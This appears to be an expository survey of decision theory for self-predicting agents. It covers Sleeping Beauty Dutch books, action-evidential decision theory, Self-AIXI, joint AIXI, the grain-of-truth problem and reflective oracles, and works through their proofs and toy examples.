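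*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde et al., 2023) describes all three standards in terms of one polynomial, the expected utility as a function of the action probabilities. The policies that are optimal in advance are its global maxima. The evidential solutions with halving are points where the probabilities in each information set are optimal given the probabilities in the others. The causal solutions with thirding are points that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the usual first-order conditions for a maximum, which some minima also satisfy. Finding a policy that is optimal in advance or an evidential solution is NP-hard, while finding a causal solution is about as hard as finding a point where gradient ascent stops.

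In some games the standards coincide. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), a responder does not know how many offers have already passed. The equilibria are the same whether she decides offer by offer or commits at the start to a probability of acceptance.

The causal result also holds only if the agent can randomise. If the driver can't, and must either continue or exit, a causal driver who plans to do either has a reason to do the other. An evidential driver with halving beliefs simply continues.

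Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the causal pairing to predictors. In one of their examples, Newcomb's predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The predictor is then right 75% of the time. An agent with thirding beliefs gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation, so taking one box has a causal advantage of

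1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 ≈ 332,667

Cooper and colleagues prove that a causal agent with suitable beliefs can accept any policy that is optimal in advance, provided that the predictor's behaviour is a differentiable function of the agent's action probabilities. If the predictor's behaviour can change discontinuously, no reasonable belief rule achieves this in some cases.

### Bets on Sleeping Beauty

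The belief rules take their names from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and she forgets the first waking. On waking, a thirder assigns heads probability 1/3, because one in three expected wakings follows heads. A halfer stays at 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake. A double halfer stays at 1/2 even after learning that it is Monday. The philosopher David Lewis, also a halfer, would move to 2/3 on learning this.

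Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, tests the pairings with Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time, knowing the arrangement, and that together guarantee a loss. Against an evidential thirder, Briggs uses these bets, each with a tiny bonus for accepting:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +$15 | −$15 |
| Each waking | −$20 | +$5 |
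| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Beauty expects to make the same choice at every waking, so an evidential thirder thinks that accepting will bring her $10 in total if the coin landed tails. She values the second bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, and with the bonus she accepts. As with the driver, she has counted the tails payoff twice. A causal thirder refuses because she considers only the $5 from the present waking. An evidential halfer also refuses, because she values the bet at −$5.

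Causal halfers are vulnerable to a different set of bets, devised by Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday, Beauty makes a bet that loses $15 if the coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails. At each waking, she is offered a bet that wins $10 if the coin landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails. A causal halfer considers this bet fair, but she makes it twice after tails, so she again loses $5 overall either way.

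Briggs also proves that causal thirders and evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books. Both accept a bet exactly when its expected total payoff over all wakings is positive. The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way at all wakings she cannot tell apart, and that accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin.

It does not follow that evidential decision theorists should accept halving. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer warns against judging beliefs by the actions they lead to, since bad actions may have other causes. For example, the belief of the agent that always presses left about which waking this is does not contribute to its mistake.

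Philosophers also disagree about the belief rules themselves. Schwarz argues in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem* that halving is the most plausible answer if rationality includes rules that link present beliefs to earlier ones, and that thirding follows if it does not. Ackermans (2026) argues against Lewis's position in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, using a case in which Beauty dreams. Beauty's probability for heads is 1/2 during the dream and falls below 1/2 once she learns that someone has woken her today.

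### Decision points that differ in an irrelevant detail

Halving is also sensitive to details that have nothing to do with the coin. Suppose that Beauty wakes twice after tails, once in a white room and once in a black one, and that she wakes only once after heads, in one of the two rooms at random. She is certain to wake in the white room at some point if the coin lands tails, and has a 1/2 chance of waking there if it lands heads. A double halfer who wakes in the white room therefore gives heads a probability of 1/3, as a thirder does, and she would do the same in the black room. Briggs counts this kind of instability against halving.

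If Beauty treats her choice in the white room as evidence only of what she does in white rooms, the change does no harm. She values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 5, or about −$3.33, and refuses it. But she may well expect to choose the same way in both rooms, because they present the same problem. Accepting then brings her $10 after tails, so she values the bet at zero and accepts it for the bonus. The waking and Sunday bets together lose her $5 whichever way the coin lands.

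The Dutch book in Conitzer (2015), *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, applies to evidential agents whether they are halfers or thirders. It requires that a choice at one decision point can be evidence about choices at others, where the agent has different but symmetrical information. Halving corrects for repeated visits to one information set, but not for evidence about choices at other information sets. If Beauty chose her policy on Sunday, she would refuse the waking bet, because accepting it in both rooms loses $5 on average.

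## Predicting one's own later actions instead of planning them

After petting the first kitten in the two-day toxoplasmosis problem, the agent assigns probability 0.68 to petting the second. SAEDT does not use this probability, because it assumes that the agent will take whichever action looks best at that point. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) proposes that an agent uncertain about its later actions should choose only the next one and predict the rest, as it predicts percepts. Wyeth calls this rule action-evidential decision theory (AEDT).

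### Choosing one action and predicting the rest

An AEDT agent takes the action with the highest expected total utility given its history and that action. Written as a recursion, with b for the action after next percept e, the value is

V(ha) = Σₑ μ(e | ha) · [u(e) + Σ_b μ(b | hae) · V(haeb)]

The inner sum averages over the agent's possible next actions, weighted by its self-model. SAEDT instead takes the maximum of V(haeb) over b. At the last step the agent has no later actions to predict, so the two rules agree.

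On the first morning with the kittens, the AEDT values are

- pet: 1 + 0.68 − 8 = −6.32
- do not pet: 0 + 0.32 − 2 = −1.68

The probability of infection is 0.8 after petting and 0.2 after restraint, as in the one-shot problem, because averaging over what the agent might do tomorrow adds no evidence. SAEDT's values are −4 for petting and about −0.6 for restraint, calculated on the assumption that the agent will leave the second kitten alone, which is treated as a sign of health. Under both rules, the agent should not pet the first kitten.

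AEDT and SAEDT differ in the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the box. In the agent's model, agents are as likely to take one box after looking as without looking. AEDT therefore assigns 500,500 to both looking and not looking, so an AEDT agent would pay nothing to avoid looking, while an SAEDT agent would pay 489,000. When the AEDT agent reaches its last choice, it takes one box if it has not looked and both boxes if it has, so its forecast of its own behaviour was wrong either way. AEDT depends on an accurate self-model much more than SAEDT does, so it suits an agent that can learn one.

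### When the agent does not control what it does later

Wyeth prefers prediction mainly because an agent may lose control of its later actions. Wyeth credits Samuel Alexander with the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave. An agent could similarly lose control by computing so hard that it overheats its own hardware.

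Suppose that staying outside a room is worth 0.5 to a robot, cleaning it is worth 1 and wrecking it is worth 0, and that the robot cleans the room on only 20% of its visits and wrecks it on the rest. A robot that plans, as AIXI and SAEDT agents do, values going in at 1 because it assumes that it will clean once inside. It keeps going in, even though it averages only 0.2. An AEDT robot whose self-model has learned the 20% rate values going in at 0.2, so it stays outside.

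The planning robot fails to learn because its history records what its body did. If the history instead recorded the commands the robot had issued, the robot would see that the command to clean often has bad results in that room, and it would plan accordingly. Wyeth and Marcus Hutter used this idea to design a variant of AIXI called "hardened AIXI". At every step, it recomputes which actions it originally chose and treats any change to them as part of the environment.

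AEDT still assumes that the agent controls its next action. If a fault always swaps two actions, hardened AIXI can learn to choose the one it does not want, while an AEDT agent chooses the one it wants and gets the other. Wyeth finds this acceptable because a decision theory is supposed to identify the action an agent should want to take if it has control. Wyeth argues informally that AEDT does well if, in every situation, either the action taken does not depend on the agent's choice or a fault replaces the chosen action with another at a small fixed rate. The agent's hypotheses must also include the true environment and the true pattern of faults.

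### Self-AIXI

Two years earlier, *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) had defined an agent that predicts its later actions for a different reason. AIXI searches through all possible futures at every step, then discards the results and starts again. Game-playing programs such as MuZero save computation by training a network to predict the moves their own search will select. Catt and colleagues intended their agent, Self-AIXI, as a theoretical ideal of this practice.

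Self-AIXI has two separate mixtures. One is over environments ν and predicts percepts:

ξ(e | ha) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | ha)

The other is over policies π and predicts the agent's own actions:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

Percepts change the weights w, and actions change the weights ω, in both cases by Bayes' rule. The agent has no fixed lifetime. Instead, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes each reward count for less the later it comes. With rewards r(e) between 0 and 1, the value of an action is

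Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | ha) · [(1 − γ) · r(e) + γ · V(hae)]

where V(h), the value the agent predicts for itself, is the average of Q(h, a) over the actions, weighted by ζ(a | h). The factor 1 − γ keeps all values between 0 and 1. At each step, Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q, adds it to the history and updates ζ.

This is AEDT's calculation, except that the agent does not treat its actions as evidence about its environment. If it were unsure whether it had the parasite, petting a kitten would not change its mind. Wyeth notes that the paper is inconsistent about whether an action the agent is considering should count as evidence about its own policy, and interprets the paper as meaning that it should.

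The action with the highest Q is at least as good as the average action that ζ predicts, so each choice is a small improvement on what the agent expected of itself. That choice then becomes data for ζ, and as ζ learns to predict these improvements, the agent's later choices start from a better forecast and improve on it. The hope is that the agent ends up behaving like AIXI without doing AIXI's search.

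### The off-policy condition

To show that it does, Catt and colleagues have to bound a gap. Let V*(h) be the value of acting optimally from history h onwards in the mixture environment, as AIXI does, and let Δ(h) = V*(h) − V(h). The gap has two parts:

Δ(h) = [V*(h) − maxₐ Q(h, a)] + [maxₐ Q(h, a) − V(h)]

The second bracket is what the agent gains by choosing its next action instead of leaving it to the self-model. On average, this gain goes to zero as ζ learns to predict the agent's choices. ζ can learn to do so if the mixture includes Self-AIXI's own policy, which is an instance of the grain-of-truth condition. Catt and colleagues assumed this condition without giving an example where it holds, and later work used reflective oracles to give examples.

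The first bracket is harder. It is at most γ times the largest gap that any next action would lead to. The agent learns about itself only from the actions it takes, so its forecast of what it would do after some other action may stay poor forever. Catt and colleagues therefore require the policy to be "sensible off-policy", which means that from some step onwards

E[maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | ha) · Δ(hae)] ≤ (1 + α) · E[Δ(hae)], with 1 + α < 1/γ

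The left side is the expected gap after the worst next action, and the right side contains the expected gap after the action the agent actually takes. So an untried action must not lead to situations where the agent's predicted behaviour falls much further short of the best than it does on the agent's usual path.

If the condition holds and the second bracket averages less than β, the average gap is less than β/(1 − γ(1 + α)). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this bound is about 18β. As the agent learns, β goes to zero, and so does the gap. The resulting theorem is that, for every environment in the agent's class, the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's goes to zero on the histories that Self-AIXI generates. Both values are measured in the mixture environment. Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in exotic cases.

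Small experiments compared two versions of an approximation of AIXI that uses tree search and a simple learned model of its environment. The original version simulated its own later moves at random, and the self-modelling version predicted them from its past behaviour. After 10,000 steps, the self-modelling version had earned more reward in three of five small environments. In a problem with a tiger behind one of two doors, for example, it averaged 0.5 per step, while the original averaged −0.29. The other two environments showed no significant difference.

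The evidence is weak because each result comes from a single run. Both versions searched several moves ahead, so the experiment compared two ways of simulating later moves and did not test choosing a single action. Unlike the theoretical agent, both versions also acted at random on about 200 of the 10,000 steps, which gave them experience of actions they would not otherwise have chosen.

### Planning k steps ahead

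Meulemans and colleagues study similar agents that have a single mixture ρ for actions and percepts together, so that an action can also be evidence about the environment. Their one-step planner follows AEDT with this learned model. "One-step" refers to the number of actions that it chooses, and it still counts all later rewards. A k-step planner chooses its next k actions and leaves the rest to the self-model:

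Qᵏ(h, a) = Σₑ ρ(e | ha) · [(1 − γ) · r(e) + γ · max_b Qᵏ⁻¹(hae, b)]

with Q¹ as the one-step value. AEDT is the case k = 1, and as k grows the agent comes ever closer to SAEDT.

Learning can lengthen an agent's effective planning horizon. Suppose an agent plans k = 2 steps ahead and its self-model at first predicts random behaviour. The agent picks its next two actions well and expects to act at random after that. Once the self-model has learned to predict these better choices, the agent picks two actions and expects to choose its later ones by looking two steps ahead as well. It is now in effect planning four steps ahead, and the self-model then learns from this improved behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues use this argument to show that planners with a fixed k come to act like planners with an unlimited horizon, but their theorem also requires the off-policy condition.

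### Sink or swim

Wyeth gives an example, suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, in which the condition fails. An agent wants to move to another island and is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Staying is worth 0.5, crossing 1 and drowning 0.

An SAEDT agent sees that it would choose to swim, so it values jumping at 1 and jumps. An AEDT agent instead uses its self-model to estimate the probability q that it would swim. Jumping is then worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, so the agent jumps only if q is greater than 1/2.

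Suppose the self-model contains two policies that both stay on the island nearly every day and are equally likely to jump. After a jump, the first would swim and the second would sink. Their weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so q is 0.4 and the agent stays. Both policies give staying the same probability, so the weights never change. If the agent were in the water, it would compare 1 for swimming with 0 for sinking, and swim. The self-model correctly predicts everything the agent does, and is wrong only about what it would do in the water, which it never enters.

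To compare this with the off-policy condition, let the choice recur every day, with γ = 0.9. The agent gets 0.5 for each day at home and nothing on the day it jumps. From the next day on, it gets 1 a day if it swims and nothing if it sinks. With q = 0.4, jumping is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, less than the 0.5 from staying, while jumping and then swimming would be worth 0.9. The gaps after each action are

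- stay another day: 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4
- jump: 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

The gap after jumping is 1.5 times the gap after staying, but the condition requires a ratio below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Whenever q is below 5/9, the agent strictly prefers to stay and the ratio is above 1.11. In this example, the condition therefore holds only if the agent already expects to swim with high enough probability. This supports Wyeth's complaint that the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion.

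The swimmer and the irradiated robot both have self-models that give a low probability to acting well later, so both decline to find out whether they would. The robot is right to decline because it would in fact malfunction, but the swimmer is wrong. A swimmer built to plan ahead would get across, but a robot built that way would go back into the room. Wyeth suspects that some such trade-off is unavoidable.

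### A failure at every fixed horizon

A two-step planner would jump, because it chooses both the jump and the stroke that follows. But planning more steps ahead does not solve the problem in general. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for every fixed k, there is a computable environment and a universal prior for which the k-step planner never comes to act optimally by the standards of its own model.

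In this environment, the agent can press up or down. When k = 1, pressing up gives a reward R until the agent first presses down, and nothing afterwards, while pressing down gives 1 if the previous press was also down, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.9 and R = 0.85, pressing up forever is worth 0.85. Pressing down forever gives nothing on the first press and 1 on every later press, which is worth 0.9. But the self-model predicts that after pressing down once, the agent would go back to pressing up, which would then give nothing. Pressing down therefore looks almost worthless, and the agent presses up forever. For larger k, the agent has to press down k times before the next press gives a reward, so the reward would always come just after the actions that it chooses.

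The self-model's belief comes from the prior. A universal prior favours short programs, and which programs are short depends on the programming language. Meulemans and colleagues construct a language that favours policies that return to up after k presses of down. They do not show that the failure occurs in every language, but their result disproves the conjecture of Catt and colleagues because it covers Self-AIXI and an ordinary universal prior over computable hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues credit Wyeth with pointing out the failure at about the same time, but without a rigorous proof.

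They also propose a remedy, letting k grow without limit as the agent gets older. Rewards far enough in the future hardly count (with γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away has about half a percent of the weight of one now), so when the plan is long enough, the actions the self-model predicts barely affect the agent's estimate of total reward. These agents become nearly optimal by the standards of their own models without the off-policy condition. But they assume they control more and more of their later actions, so this remedy gives up the advantage that prediction had for the robot.

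### Trusting oneself to carry on

Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy condition with one that is easier to interpret. The idea is that an agent should do well if it is nearly certain that it will keep following its own decision rule. Let ψ be the true environment, which Wyeth assumes is deterministic, π the policy that AEDT produces, and ξ the agent's prior, which now covers actions and percepts together. The proposed theorem is that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that π is within ε of optimal in ψ if ξ gives the combination of ψ and π a weight of at least 1 − δ.

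When δ = 0, the agent's policy is optimal if the agent predicts its own later choices correctly and each of them is the best one given those that follow. Wyeth's proof tries to show that the policy is still close to optimal when δ is small. It replaces the predicted value after each step with the value of the best next action, which loses at most δ each time, and repeats this until the remaining rewards are negligible.

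In a note added to the proof, Wyeth describes the theorem as broken. The replacement is valid along the path the agent follows, but its values can be too low after an action the agent would not take. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a special kind of reflective oracle might allow a repair. The note was still there in May 2026, without a corrected proof.

The theorem can fail in a variant of sink or swim. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.999 to the truth, which is that it always stays on the island but would swim if it were in the water. Nearly all of the remaining 0.001 goes to a hypothesis on which it jumps and then sinks. Because the true hypothesis gives jumping probability zero, the agent is almost certain, conditional on jumping, that it will sink. It therefore stays and gets 0.5 instead of 1. Reducing the 0.001 makes no difference. The agent that took the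 right-hand path to be a sign of damaged circuits made the same kind of mistake.

An occasional accident would change the result. If the trusted hypothesis had the agent fall into the water on 1% of days, it would contribute 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999 to the probability of being in the water, and the rival hypothesis would contribute about 0.001. The agent would then expect to swim with probability 0.91 if it were in the water, and staying would no longer look best. Self-trust is enough in this example if the agent's doubt about itself is smaller than its chance of falling in by accident.

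## Learning one model of actions and percepts

Self-AIXI keeps separate beliefs about itself and its environment, whereas the k-step planners learn a single model of the whole history. If a taste for kittens and an illness have a common cause, such a model can learn the connection from experience. Everitt and colleagues had to write that connection into the environment model by hand.

### Joint AIXI

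Wyeth and Hutter call the most direct version of this idea joint AIXI. Its hypotheses assign probabilities to actions as well as percepts, whereas AIXI's assign them only to percepts. Meulemans and colleagues call such a hypothesis a universe, because it describes the agent and everything around it. Joint AIXI's prior is the universal distribution over complete histories, and the agent plans in the environment converted from this prior.

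The universes are the hidden state, and joint AIXI updates their weights twice at every step. After the action, it shifts weight toward universes in which that action was likely. It updates the weights again after the percept. The update on the action makes joint AIXI an action-evidential agent, and AIXI lacks it.

The first update affects the agent's predictions only if the prior connects the agent's behaviour with its surroundings. A universe that gives every action a positive probability splits into a policy and an environment. Suppose each universe's prior weight is the product of a weight for its policy and a weight for its environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that actions then change only the agent's beliefs about its policy, and that the agent plans as it would with a separate model of the environment.

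### Two universes

A small example shows what the first update does over several steps. An agent chooses between two acts, a and b, again and again. It considers two universes equally likely:

| Universe | Probability of a | Payoff of a | Payoff of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| U2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The agent does not see its payoffs until after the last step, so its own acts are its only evidence. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume it considers only the next payoff when choosing each act.

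At the first step, taking a would make U1 nine times as likely as U2, so a is worth 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. Taking b would make U2 nine times as likely, so b is worth 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. The agent takes b. The next two steps go as follows:

| Acts so far | Probability of U2 | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| b, b | 0.988 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

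After two b's, the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of U2. Taking a would lower them to 9 to 1, but U2 would still be probable, and a is worth more under U2, so the agent switches to a. If it had never treated its acts as evidence, it would have left the probability of U2 at 0.5, valued a at 0.55 and b at 0.50, and taken a from the start.

The switch does not last, because taking a brings the odds back to 9 to 1, where they stood after a single b. The agent therefore takes b next and alternates between the two forever. Neither universe contains an agent that alternates like this. In one, the agent takes a nine times in ten, and in the other one time in ten, independently of what it did before. Whenever the real agent is about to take a, its model gives that act a probability of only 0.11, and further experience never improves the forecast.

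### An environment that copies the action

Joint AIXI has far more hypotheses than this agent, but none of them describes its own behaviour either. The universal distribution is guaranteed to learn a sequence only if one of its hypotheses generates that sequence, and half of joint AIXI's history consists of its own actions. It is hard to prove anything useful about those actions, so Wyeth and Hutter examine the worst case, as if an opponent had chosen them to make learning difficult.

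In their simple test environment, the agent sends a 0 or a 1, and the percept is the same digit. Using a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the joint model never converges to this rule. Its probability for the correct percept keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed margin, so the product of these probabilities, which is the probability the converted environment gives to the whole series of percepts, goes to zero. AIXI's mixture of environments cannot fail in this way because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses. That hypothesis gives the true percepts probability 1, so the mixture's probability for them never drops below the hypothesis's prior weight.

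In a second, more favourable theorem, Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised joint model learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the agent does. Its probability for the percept that comes next tends to 1. Before normalisation, the universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, because some programs run forever without producing another symbol. Normalising divides each probability by their sum. If the model gave 0.60 to the right percept and 0.01 to the wrong one, normalising would raise the probability of the right one to about 0.98.

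Normalising doesn't change the ratio of the right percept's probability to the wrong one's, so on the bad sequences that ratio must already grow without limit in the original model. Together, the two theorems therefore show that the original model fails on these sequences because it keeps assigning some probability to there being no next digit, not because it comes to predict the wrong one. Meulemans and colleagues interpret missing probability of this kind as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. If rewards are never negative, an agent that planned with this model would undervalue its future.

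Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but they have no proof either way. The negative theorem is about the model and an imagined opponent. The agent itself is only presumed to fail, because nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one of the bad sequences. No computer program can generate them, but joint AIXI is not a computer program either, so this does not rule it out.

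### A grain of truth

An agent is safe from such failures if its prior gives positive weight to the process that generates its history, which is called the grain-of-truth condition. If the true process ν has prior weight w, then the mixture ρ satisfies ρ(h) ≥ w · ν(h) for every history h, and two guarantees follow. By a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, the mixture's predictions of the entire future converge to the true ones with probability one, even if the process keeps changing. The expected total prediction error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is also at most log(1/w). For a prior weight of one in a thousand, this total is less than 10 bits, however long the agent runs.

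A dualistic agent has to learn its environment, while an agent with a joint model also has to learn its own policy, which depends on the prior. One can try to add the missing hypothesis to the prior. Suppose the true payoffs in the example are those of U2, and add a third universe, U3, with the same payoffs and an agent that acts in the order b, b, a, b, a, b and so on. The agent's choices stay the same whatever weight U3 gets, so the prior now has a grain of truth and the agent learns to predict itself perfectly.

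Adding a policy to the model class to describe an agent's behaviour usually changes that behaviour. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example with two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some step t or until someone defects, and then always defect. The best reply to any such belief is another policy of the same form, so the class has a grain of truth, meaning that it contains the policies the players actually follow. If the players also consider tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move, the best reply may fall outside the class. Adding that reply changes the players' beliefs, which can change the best reply again.

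Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who satisfy the condition in a repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's policy is a best reply to the others. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class. For two decades, researchers had only small examples and several impossibility results.

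The universal class fails the condition because the agent is harder to compute than any hypothesis in the class. The class contains the hypotheses whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, by printing lower bounds that rise towards the true number. To choose an action, AIXI or joint AIXI has to determine which of two values is greater, and rising lower bounds on both values are never enough to determine this. Allowing hypotheses that need a more powerful computer does not in itself help, because an agent that plans with the larger class needs a still more powerful one.

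### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle breaks this chain. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult, and a reflective oracle can answer questions even about programs that consult it. Given a program T, an input x and a number p, it answers yes if T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

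The random answers prevent contradictions. Leike and colleagues consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would output 1, so either answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at exactly the threshold the oracle may answer at random. Other thresholds work the same way. If the threshold is 0.3, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.7, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

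The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle may treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.5 to 0.7, provided its answers are consistent. The oracle thus assigns every program probabilities that sum to one. Other programs can estimate these probabilities to any precision by repeatedly querying the oracle about a threshold and halving the remaining interval.

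With such an oracle, the agent can plan and still belong to its own hypothesis class, because both the agent and its hypotheses are programs with access to the oracle. To choose between two actions, the agent can query the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly if the first action is better. Ordinary computation cannot handle ties, but the oracle resolves them by picking one of the two actions at random.

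Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist, but their proof gives no way to find one. Leike and colleagues give a procedure whose answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. At stage k, it considers possible answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs the programs the questions are about for k steps to check whether the answers contradict what the programs do. It keeps extending a set of answers that passes these checks. The procedure doesn't show how close the answers are at any stage. An oracle of this kind cannot decide whether an arbitrary program halts, because its random answers don't give enough information.

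### Agents inside their own class of hypotheses

Nine years later, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed this solution. The coauthors, including Leike and Taylor, acknowledge that the earlier paper neither stated nor proved a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new paper constructs a mixture of all policies computable with the oracle that is itself a policy computable with the oracle.

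The weights are difficult to handle because priors that favour simplicity have weights that a program can only approximate from below, and computing a conditional probability requires dividing by a sum of them. A rising lower bound in the denominator gives a falling upper bound on the fraction, so the fraction can't be approximated from below this way. Wyeth and colleagues therefore write a program that has access to its own description, queries the oracle for the probability it assigned to the earlier actions, and uses the answer as the denominator. The resulting mixture dominates every policy in the class and can be used to build a Self-AIXI whose self-model has the grain of truth that Catt and colleagues assumed.

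Meulemans and colleagues apply the method to joint models. Their class contains every computable universe, and also universes in which agents using the joint model interact with one another and with a computable environment. These agents may plan a fixed number of steps ahead or without limit. Because such an agent's own universe has positive weight, its predictions of both its percepts and its own actions converge to the truth on the histories it actually generates. This convergence is not guaranteed for Joint AIXI.

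They also construct a second oracle, which answers queries only about the mixture itself. A program can query whether the mixture's probability for a given next symbol exceeds p, and the mixture averages over programs that can make such queries. Meulemans and colleagues call this mixture a reflective universal inductor. It leaves out the probability that a program never finishes instead of assigning it arbitrarily to some symbol, and it resembles a trained prediction model more closely. However, all agents must share one prior, and each program must fix in advance how many queries it may make before each output. This limit rules out exact planning, but an agent may still plan further ahead and more accurately as it gets older.

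Both solutions require unlimited computing time and assume that everyone consults the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find the second assumption hard to justify for separate agents, since the oracle settles otherwise arbitrary matters in a particular way. They consider it sensible for an agent predicting itself, which can use one oracle for all its beliefs. The agent's predictions should still converge even if the world around it uses no oracle.

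### How much a joint model changes

Wyeth shows that, given a reflective oracle, one joint model and two separate models assign every history the same probability up to a constant factor, so the choice between them matters less than it seems to. A program that uses the separate self-model for actions and the separate environment model for percepts is a universe, so the joint model includes it with some positive weight. Conversely, the joint model's predictions of percepts form an environment, which the separate environment model includes, and its predictions of actions form a policy, which the self-model includes. If the environment and the policy each have a weight of 1/100, the separate models give every history at least 1/10,000 of the probability that the joint model gives it.

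Wyeth concludes that the choice amounts to an inductive bias, a difference in what the agent initially finds plausible. Self-AIXI can learn to predict as if it were part of the world, and an agent with a joint model can learn that it is not part of the world. In the toxoplasmosis problem, for instance, Self-AIXI includes the converted environment among its possible environments, so after seeing enough cases it would predict illness at the same rates as an SAEDT agent.

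When there is little data, a constant-factor difference between two models' probabilities can still lead to different decisions, one good and one bad. In the one-shot problem, the joint model gives probability 0.4 to being infected and petting the kitten, and 0.1 to being healthy and petting it. A model that treats the action and the infection as independent gives 0.25 to each. These probabilities differ by a factor of at most 2.5, yet petting is worth −7 under the joint model and −4 under the independent one. With more experience, the two models' predictions converge, but only for actions that the agent takes often enough to learn from.

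### Actions the agent almost never takes

A grain of truth ensures accurate predictions of what will happen, but this guarantee does not cover what would follow an action that the agent rejects. Let η be the model's largest error in the probability of any event at the next step, and let p be the probability that the agent takes a certain action. The model's probability for what follows that action can then be wrong by as much as 2η/p. With η = 0.001, the limit is 0.004 for an action with probability 0.5 and 0.2 for an action with probability 0.01. If the agent is certain to avoid an action, the model's accuracy about everything else places no limit on this error.

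The agent with three universes has this problem. It takes b at every even step, although a would give a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.8. U3, the true universe, rules out taking a at these steps, so the estimate for a depends only on U1 and U2. These two would be equally likely given the record if the agent did take a, so the estimate is 0.55. If the three universes start with equal weights, the model's probability for a falls from 0.09 at the second step to 0.015 at the fourth and 0.0014 at the sixth, but the estimate stays at 0.55. The agent predicts its own behaviour more and more accurately, but its long-run average reward is 0.85 instead of the 0.9 it could have had.

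Such mistakes can be any size. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents can follow any set of deterministic policies, each believing its own policy is best, without ever observing anything that contradicts their beliefs.

Wyeth considers an agent that reads its own source code and so becomes almost certain of its decisions. The agent's mixture never gives any finite history probability zero, so every estimate is defined. It is an open problem how the estimates behave as learning drives an action's probability towards zero. A fixed minimum chance of taking each action avoids this problem, because p then stays constant while η shrinks.

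Suppose the agent in the example takes the act it did not intend with probability 0.01, and U3 includes these slips. If no slip has happened yet, the estimate for a rises to 0.68 at the fourth step and 0.85 at the sixth, where the agent takes a on purpose. The estimate is much better, but U3 no longer describes the agent. A prior with a grain of truth would also have to contain the new behaviour, and only a class as rich as those built with oracles can be relied on to contain it.

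Bayesian agents also explore on their own when they expect the information to be useful. Leike and colleagues point out that this may not be enough when a mistake could be permanent, because the agent then never tries actions that it wrongly expects to be harmful. They instead use Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Agents that do this eventually play nearly best replies to one another in any computable game, even if they do not know the game at first. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting the method to joint models for future work.

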